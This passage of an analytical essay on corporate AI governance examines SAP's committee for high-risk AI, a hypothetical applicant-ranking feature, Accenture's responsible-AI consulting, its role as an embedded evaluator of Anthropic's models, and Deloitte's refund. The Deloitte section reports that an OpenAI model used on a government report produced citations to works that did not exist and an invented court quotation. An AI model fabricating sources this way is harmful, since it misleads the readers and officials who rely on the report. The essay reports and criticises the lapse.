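The first criterion is very wide, because almost every feature in personnel software handles personal data. The EU's AI Act does not treat a system as high-risk for that reason alone. A wide rule is harder for a product team to argue its way around, but it could also send the committee far more cases than 12 busy managers can study. The staff who prepare the files would then in effect decide them. In SAP's *Fairness, Transparency, and Human Involvement*, Sebastian Wieczorek, who led the company's work on AI ethics, said that experts such as those on his team accompany the mandatory review throughout. The committee may well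 spend most of its time confirming what they propose.

### A feature that ranks job applicants

Suppose the team behind SuccessFactors, SAP's personnel software, wants to add a feature that reads and ranks job applications for a recruiter. The example is invented, but the 2023 handbook takes a SuccessFactors team through the same stages.

The feature crosses no red line. SAP forbids AI whose purpose is "for discrimination", so a tool that unintentionally favours men has a serious fault but is not prohibited. A feature that scored applicants' characters from their social media posts might be, because it would come close to social scoring.

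It clearly counts as high-risk, however:

| Criterion | Does the ranking feature meet it? |
|---|---|
| Personal data | Yes. It reads names, education and work history |
| Sensitive personal data | Possibly. A CV can reveal religion or health, and a video interview would add face and voice |
| Automated decisions | Yes if it rejects people by itself. Probably not if a recruiter decides, under the 2023 definition |
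| Possible harm | Yes. A low rank can cost someone a job |
| Sensitive sector | Yes. Employment is on the list |

The answer on automated decisions is uncertain because the 2023 handbook by Lombana Diaz and colleagues makes an exception for "any recommender system". This distinction is doubtful, since a recruiter who receives 500 applications and reads only the top 20 has in effect let the software reject the other 480. The exception makes no difference here because three other criteria apply, but it might matter for a feature that recommends which suppliers a company should drop. That feature might use no personal data and belong to no sensitive sector, so it would reach the committee only under the criterion on harm.

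The team would therefore have to take the ranking feature to the committee before developing it further, and might have to change it. The committee could ask for tests on balanced data and for a way to let recruiters overrule the ranking. Under the 2022 policy, SAP also had to make sure such a system could explain a decision to the person affected in enough detail for them to challenge it.

Some of SAP's other safeguards help the customer more than the applicant. SAP requires an on-screen notice whenever someone uses an AI feature, and a fuller one for high-risk features, but here the recruiter sees it rather than the applicant. SAP may also use customers' data to develop new AI features if they have agreed to this in their contract. Customers can later opt out, but applicants whose records are in the data have no say in the agreement. SAP could in principle use past hiring decisions to help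 train the ranking, along with any prejudice in them.

Applicants do have one direct route to SAP. Lombana Diaz and Welsch explain that anyone affected by one of SAP's AI systems, inside or outside the company, can report a concern anonymously through a tool called SpeakOut. But a rejected applicant would first have to know that the employer had used SAP's software and that the software had ranked the applications.

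### The rule on surveillance

In 2022 SAP prohibited targeted surveillance of people only when it had "the purpose of disregarding or abusing" their human rights, and the 2023 handbook kept nearly the same condition. Hardly any customer buys software for that purpose. The police would say they wanted to catch suspects, and an employer would say it wanted to prevent theft. Both could watch people very closely without breaking the rule, and SAP's reviewers would usually have to rely on the customer's own account of its motive.

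Version 3.0 drops the condition. SAP now bans AI for "human surveillance to target individuals or groups", whether by biometrics or by analysing other identifiable features, and it names emotion recognition as well as facial recognition. The new rule is stricter than the old one and, on paper, stricter than Salesforce's AI policy, which makes an exception for law enforcement.

How the rule applies now depends largely on what SAP counts as surveillance and as targeting. IBM's platform for the Home Office would probably have passed the 2022 test, because looking for suspects does not in itself abuse their rights. Under the new wording, the result depends on whether comparing a photograph with a database of faces is surveillance, which is close to what IBM and Amnesty International disagreed about. Some cases nearer to SAP's own business are harder. A program that flags unusual expense claims,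 for example, monitors identifiable employees and singles some of them out. SAP presumably does not regard that as surveillance, but a strict reader of the rule might.

### Whether the committee approves or recommends

SAP has described the committee's power in two ways. According to its course on responsible AI, the committee "approves high-risk use cases", and SAP may stop them. According to its September 2024 article, the committee reviews a high-risk case and recommends "what, if any, further action" to take. A product division might try to resist a recommendation.

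The 2022 policy mostly supports the weaker version. SAP asked the committee to advise staff and provide "guidance/direction" on use cases. If a business unit and the committee could not agree, the case went to the Sustainability Council, a body of senior leaders from across the company. Cases with wider implications for SAP could go to the Executive Board, which had to decide whether to allow or prohibit them. One sentence does refer to the committee's "deliberation and decision", but under the procedure as a whole, more senior people made the final decision on disputed cases.

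The two descriptions are easier to reconcile if the power to review a product is separate from the power to refuse it. By 2023 a team could not proceed with a high-risk case until the committee had assessed it. The committee could therefore delay a product, but that doesn't mean it could cancel one against a division's wishes. The policy did bar a system from going ahead in its proposed form if nobody could find an ethically acceptable trade-off. The governance chapter of version 3.0 is the place to check for any change in these powers, since a policy carries more weight than a training course.

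In its web summary of sustainability reporting for 2025, SAP lists "safeguarding ethical AI use" among its aims but doesn't say how many cases it assessed, changed or stopped. Those figures would show how the arrangement works in practice. Salesforce, by contrast, publishes the number of use cases it reviews. In the 2023 handbook's SuccessFactors example, the committee gives its instructions and the team moves forward.

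### What outsiders have checked

SAP holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which auditors also applied to parts of IBM and Salesforce. The standard requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor then checks that the organisation does these things. According to SAP's *Responsible AI*, the certificate covers the company's internal AI governance and key products, including its assistant, Joule, and SAP AI Core, a platform for running AI models.

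This is better evidence than SAP's own description of its process. The auditor's work on internal governance should be relevant to the procedure for reviewing the applicant-ranking feature. But the standard lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so an auditor could confirm that the committee had reviewed the feature on time and with the right documents even if its decision was poor.

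Comparisons between companies are less informative. Lombana Diaz and Welsch cite research by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO on 2,972 companies, of which only 12.4%, including SAP, had a policy to ensure human oversight of AI. That puts SAP ahead of most large companies, but the research checked only whether a policy existed. A company could meet that standard even if its recruiters accepted the software's ranking of applicants without reading the applications.

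The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that compares large companies, has assessed 200 technology firms on ethical AI. SAP says the Alliance has acknowledged it as a leader in responsible AI. Such assessments draw largely on what companies publish, and SAP publishes a lot, so the praise has the same limits as IBM's transparency score.

To find out whether the ranking feature treated people fairly, someone would have to compare how it ranked men and women with similar qualifications and check whom the recruiters interviewed. Employers hold most of those records, so even SAP might need their permission to see them.

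## Accenture and the business of selling responsible AI

Accenture is a consulting and technology services company that had about 779,000 employees in 2025. Like SAP, Salesforce and IBM, it has rules for its own AI, but it also sells rules to other organisations, along with reviews, tests and monitoring. IBM does some of this through its governance software and consulting arm. At Accenture, though, the service for clients is much better documented than the internal controls, and one executive speaks for both.

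### From Chowdhury to Chakraborty

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist with a doctorate in political science, began leading Accenture's responsible AI practice in 2017. The following year the practice released a fairness tool. It measured how closely a client's other data tracked attributes such as age or gender, compared a model's error rates between groups, and estimated how much accuracy the client would lose by equalizing those rates. The tool could show a bank that its model wrongly refused women more often than men, but the bank still had to decide what to do.

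In 2019 Accenture published a guide, *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees*, with the Ethics Institute at Northeastern University. It advised companies to decide early what a committee is for, what expertise it needs, when staff should consult it and what authority it has. Chowdhury left Accenture in 2020 and later led an AI ethics team at Twitter.

Accenture appointed its first chief responsible AI officer, Arnab Chakraborty, on 14 May 2024. The announcement presented the appointment mainly as a service to clients (Accenture, 2024). The chief executive, Julie Sweet, said, "We do this for ourselves, and we can use that example." Soon afterwards Chakraborty told HFS Research, an industry analyst firm, that his role sat within the Data and AI practice, which he had helped lead for 12 years. His task was to build it out "as a business focus for Accenture". Accenture created the post inside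 a business that sells AI projects, whereas Salesforce moved its ethics office in with the people who build its products.

Chakraborty still held the title in December 2025, when *Accenture exec gets real on transformation* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported on his appearance at a Fortune conference. He is also co-chief executive of a joint venture that Accenture formed in January 2025 with Telstra, an Australian telecoms company. MWC Barcelona's undated speaker biography, *Arnab Chakraborty*, lists both posts and gives Melbourne as his base.

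The joint venture exists largely to speed up Telstra's work on data and AI. A Telstra executive said at the conference that the company had a five-year plan for this work and wanted to finish it in two years. The work includes cutting 80 separate data platforms to three. Chakraborty's two jobs fit together well if responsible AI is mainly a service, because he can try out at Telstra what he recommends to other clients. But if he is supposed to be a check on Accenture, the jobs may conflict, since he might have to delay a project he was hired to speed up. Someone else may review the joint venture's AI, but neither Lichtenberg nor the biography mentions such a person.

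### What a client buys

Suppose a health insurer wants to use AI to set premiums and hires Accenture to help it do so responsibly. The steps in this invented example are the ones Accenture describes.

Accenture first helps the insurer write principles, policies and standards and set up a body to apply them, probably a committee of the insurer's own managers. Chakraborty advises companies to do this before regulation forces them to. Many clients have already taken this step. He told HFS Research that organisations generally have their principles and policies in place but that "some of it is paperwork".

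The next step is to find out what AI the insurer already uses, including AI from its suppliers, and how risky each use is. Chakraborty says he can get five different answers when he asks executives what AI they have. The insurer should end up with a list of its systems, a risk level for each and a plan for reducing the risks. If it uses the platform that Accenture (2024) announced with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, it can also compare itself with benchmark data from several industries.

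Accenture then tests the systems. For the premium model, it might check whether higher prices in some postcodes closely follow ethnicity. Chakraborty insists that these tests need proper software, not just a questionnaire. The insurer gets the results and proposed fixes. Accenture also runs academies for clients' directors and senior managers, who would otherwise have to approve a model they do not understand.

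Finally, the insurer can pay Accenture for a managed service, in which Accenture monitors the insurer's models and helps it keep up with changing rules. Models become less reliable when the people they assess start to differ from those in the training data, so a premium model that was fair at launch may not stay fair. A small insurer may get better monitoring this way than it could afford to build. Accenture gets continuing income from what would have been a single project, and has little reason to make the insurer self-sufficient.

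If an insurer's premiums turn out to be discriminatory, the insurer has to answer for it. Accenture offers to "help" and "support" clients with compliance but does not promise that they will comply. The EU's AI Act treats AI used to price health insurance as high-risk and places the main duties on the system's provider and the organisation that uses it, not on a firm that only gives advice. If Accenture also built the model, it might count as the provider, depending largely on whose name the system goes into service under. Whether the insurer could recover its losses from Accenture would depend on their contract, and such contracts are seldom public.

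Accenture's practice therefore has less formal power over the premium model than SAP's committee has over an SAP product. It can warn the insurer or give up the work. The insurer's own committee, which Accenture helped design, decides whether to launch.

### Accenture's own programme

Accenture added AI commitments to its Code of Business Ethics in 2017 and set up a company-wide programme in 2022. Under the programme, according to the May 2024 announcement, it tracks where it uses AI and for what, assesses the risk, takes steps to reduce it and monitors systems after deployment. All employees get some training in responsible AI, and those who build systems get deeper technical training. In April 2025 Chakraborty told the magazine Leaders that the programme covered the whole workforce.

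Accenture sells these same steps to clients, which is somewhat reassuring because the company has at least tried its own advice on a very large organisation. But the public descriptions leave out who decides disputed cases, what sends a case to a more senior body, and whether anyone can stop a project against the wishes of the team that earns the fee. They also do not make clear whether the systems Accenture builds for clients go through the same review as those it uses itself. SAP publishes its escalation criteria and Salesforce counts its reviews, but Accenture provides neither criteria nor a count, even though it offers its programme as a model for clients.

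### The claim that only 2% of companies are ready

Accenture often supports its case for these services by citing a statistic that only 2% of companies have "fully operationalized" responsible AI. The May 2024 announcement gives no sample size or definition for the figure. Chakraborty told HFS Research that Accenture had asked senior executives how important it was to deal with the risks of generative AI, and 96% called it a top priority. Accenture then asked how far they had put responsible AI into practice "end to end", and 2% had done so fully.

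The 2% is therefore based on executives' assessments of their own companies, and Accenture did not inspect their systems. The figure also depends heavily on the word "fully", since few executives would say that their company had fully put anything into practice, including cybersecurity or fire safety. When HFS Research asked Chakraborty whether the 2% matched his experience, he said it did, then spoke about how few organisations had scaled up generative AI. How widely a company uses AI is a separate matter from how well it governs it, since a company can use little AI and govern it well.

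A larger survey, which Accenture ran with Stanford University, is much more informative. Accenture's *From compliance to confidence* (2024) sorts 1,000 companies in 22 countries into four stages. It reports that 8% had only set principles, 78% had built a programme, 14% had put responsible AI into practice, and none had reached the top stage of "pioneer", which requires a company to anticipate risks, keep improving and extend its efforts to its suppliers and partners. Chakraborty was still quoting the 2% to Leaders the following year, although 14% would have been the more natural figure for companies that act on their principles.

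In its report on the Asia-Pacific region, Accenture uses an even looser definition. It says 1% of companies there have "fully operationalized" their efforts, and describes these companies as taking a "future-oriented approach that unlocks the true value of AI". By that description, a company that controls its risks well could still fail to qualify because it lacks ambition.

Other firms that sell similar advice have published very different figures. EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (June 2025) reported that a third of companies had responsible controls for their current AI models. PwC (2025) found that only 18% of companies were at an early stage.

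| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture, 2024 | Responsible AI "fully operationalized" | 2% |
| Accenture and Stanford, 2024 | Responsible AI put into practice | 14% |
| Accenture and Stanford, 2024 | "Pioneer" stage | 0% |
| EY, 2025 | Responsible controls for current models | About 33% |
| PwC, 2025 | Still at an early stage | 18% |

These results do not necessarily contradict one another, because each firm asked about something different, but they show how much freedom a survey's sponsor has in choosing what to ask. Accenture benefits from a standard that almost every potential client fails. PwC's more favorable figure suggests that sellers do not always exaggerate the need, though PwC also reported that 58% of executives thought responsible AI improved returns and efficiency, which also helps sell the service.

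Executives may also overrate their own programmes, in which case the true figures are worse. BCG (2021), another consultancy, surveyed more than 1,000 large organisations and judged that 55% had overestimated the maturity of their programmes.

The claims about profit deserve more doubt. According to Accenture's full report on the Stanford survey, executives expect their AI-related revenue to rise by 18% on average when their company becomes a pioneer. No company in the survey was a pioneer, so the executives were guessing. Accenture's *Responsible AI From Risk Mitigation to Value Creation*, written with AWS, repeats the 18% figure as something its research "reveals".

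### Why the staff lack authority

A company can have principles and a programme but give the people who carry them out little power. Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang, Henriette Cramer and Rumman Chowdhury examined this problem in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), interviewing 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations on four continents. Rakova and Chowdhury worked at Accenture during the research.

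Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press or a coming law. Responsibility for the work was often unclear, so either no team took it on or people did it on top of their normal jobs. Companies judged staff by measures such as revenue and product launches, none of which counted harms prevented. An employee who delayed a product to fix a bias could therefore miss a target and get no credit for the fix. People also found that their team's incentives conflicted with their company's mission statement.

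The sample is small and probably over-represents people who care about the subject, so it cannot show how common these problems are. It is more useful for explaining how they arise, and the explanation fits what is known about the four companies. IBM's focal points, for example, belong to the units whose proposals they assess.

More recent evidence suggests that the gap between programmes and practice has lasted. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025), an academic conference paper analysing the Stanford survey, called for companies to close the gap between planning and execution. Nearly all the companies surveyed had a programme, so the lack of one is no longer the usual obstacle. But four of the paper's seven authors work for Accenture, and the survey asked executives, who may not know what their ethics staff are unable to do. Weak authority is one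 plausible reason for the gap, but a lack of money or technical skill could also produce it.

Ryan Whelan, who heads Accenture's cyber intelligence work, gave a similar account in August 2026. He told Alspach (2026), in *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer*, that too many companies discuss the risks of AI separately from their plans to expand it. He wanted companies to give one executive full power to restrain their use of AI. Accenture's chief responsible AI officer is senior enough for such a role, but his duties also include winning and running AI business.

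### Installing AI and judging its safety

Accenture earns far more from putting AI into companies than it could from advising them to wait. *Accenture CEO* (Fairfield, 2026) reports that the firm took in $18.7 billion in the fourth quarter of its 2026 financial year, and that more than 400 clients began their first advanced AI work with it during that year. Sweet said that AI was "now embedded across all of our work". If the insurer's premium model fails its tests, Accenture may lose the fee for installing it and perhaps the monitoring contract as well. This incentive would matter even if it led honest testers to call a doubtful result acceptable only a little more often than a disinterested firm would.

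One argument for having Accenture assess the systems it installs is that the installer knows them best. It has seen the data, the shortcuts and the arguments about them, while an outsider may get two weeks and a folder of documents. Installers can also fix a problem as soon as they find it. This strongly supports having Accenture test the model during development, but it is a weaker reason to let Accenture make the final judgement, because the people who know about the shortcuts may have taken them themselves.

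Financial auditing went through a similar dispute. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from the American energy company Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then barred auditors of listed American companies from keeping a client's books or installing its financial information systems. Other US rules forbid an auditor to have a close business relationship with the company it audits, and a public body inspects the auditors' work. The audited company still pays the auditor, so some conflict of interest remains.

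Deloitte, EY and PwC may not install the financial systems of a listed American company that they audit. No comparable general rule applies to AI, so Accenture may build an insurer's model and also test and monitor it. Requiring a second firm to do the checking would cost the insurer more, since that firm would have to learn how the model works. A reasonable compromise would be to require a separate final check only for high-risk uses such as the insurer's.

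### Accenture as Anthropic's evaluator

Accenture's agreement with the AI developer Anthropic raises the same problem on a larger scale. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on its AI model, Claude, for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture's use of Claude Code, a programming tool, was to be Anthropic's largest deployment. Nine months later, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture would also assess the safety of its models. Accenture's evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, attack the models to find weaknesses and test the safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026).

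On the same day, 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with the companies they evaluate, a condition Accenture does not meet. Chowdhury, who now runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, signed the letter.

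Anthropic has been fairly open about part of the problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company will pay for the work itself but says pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may pass the financial test, because even all of Anthropic's $1 billion would come to about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's revenue at the latest quarterly rate. The operational test is harder to pass, because tens of thousands of Accenture's programmers are due to use Claude Code and it has a dedicated business selling Claude to clients.

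Anthropic has also given employee-like access to another evaluator, METR, a non-profit that will publish its own risk assessments. If METR and Accenture examine the same models, a lenient report from one would be easier to spot. But that depends on what they are allowed to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this because they were concerned about trade secrets.

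Non-profits are not automatically independent either. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that several organisations in the forum behind the letter share board members, past employers in the industry and a small circle of charitable funders. The head of Guidelight, one of these organisations, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties are a weakness, but a former job at a laboratory is a smaller conflict of interest than a current business selling that laboratory's products.

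### Deloitte's refund

Deloitte is a test of whether a firm that sells advice on responsible AI follows its own advice. The firm promotes a "trustworthy AI" framework that includes transparency and accountability. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a report for which it had agreed to pay Deloitte about A$440,000. The report assessed a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss obligations such as job appointments.

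Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version, released in October, disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model, which the original had not mentioned. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

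Deloitte failed to meet the ordinary standards of its own framework. It did not tell the client's readers that it had used AI, and nobody caught false references that a search would have exposed. This was a failure of everyday supervision, so it does not prove that Deloitte's advice to clients is bad. Similar lapses may have occurred elsewhere. In November 2025, the Canadian news site The Independent reported false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for Newfoundland and Labrador.

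In Australia, Deloitte bore part of the cost because it had written the report. The department had published that report, so an outsider could check its references. Accenture's assessment of the insurer's premium model would normally stay with the insurer, so an outsider like Rudge would not see it.
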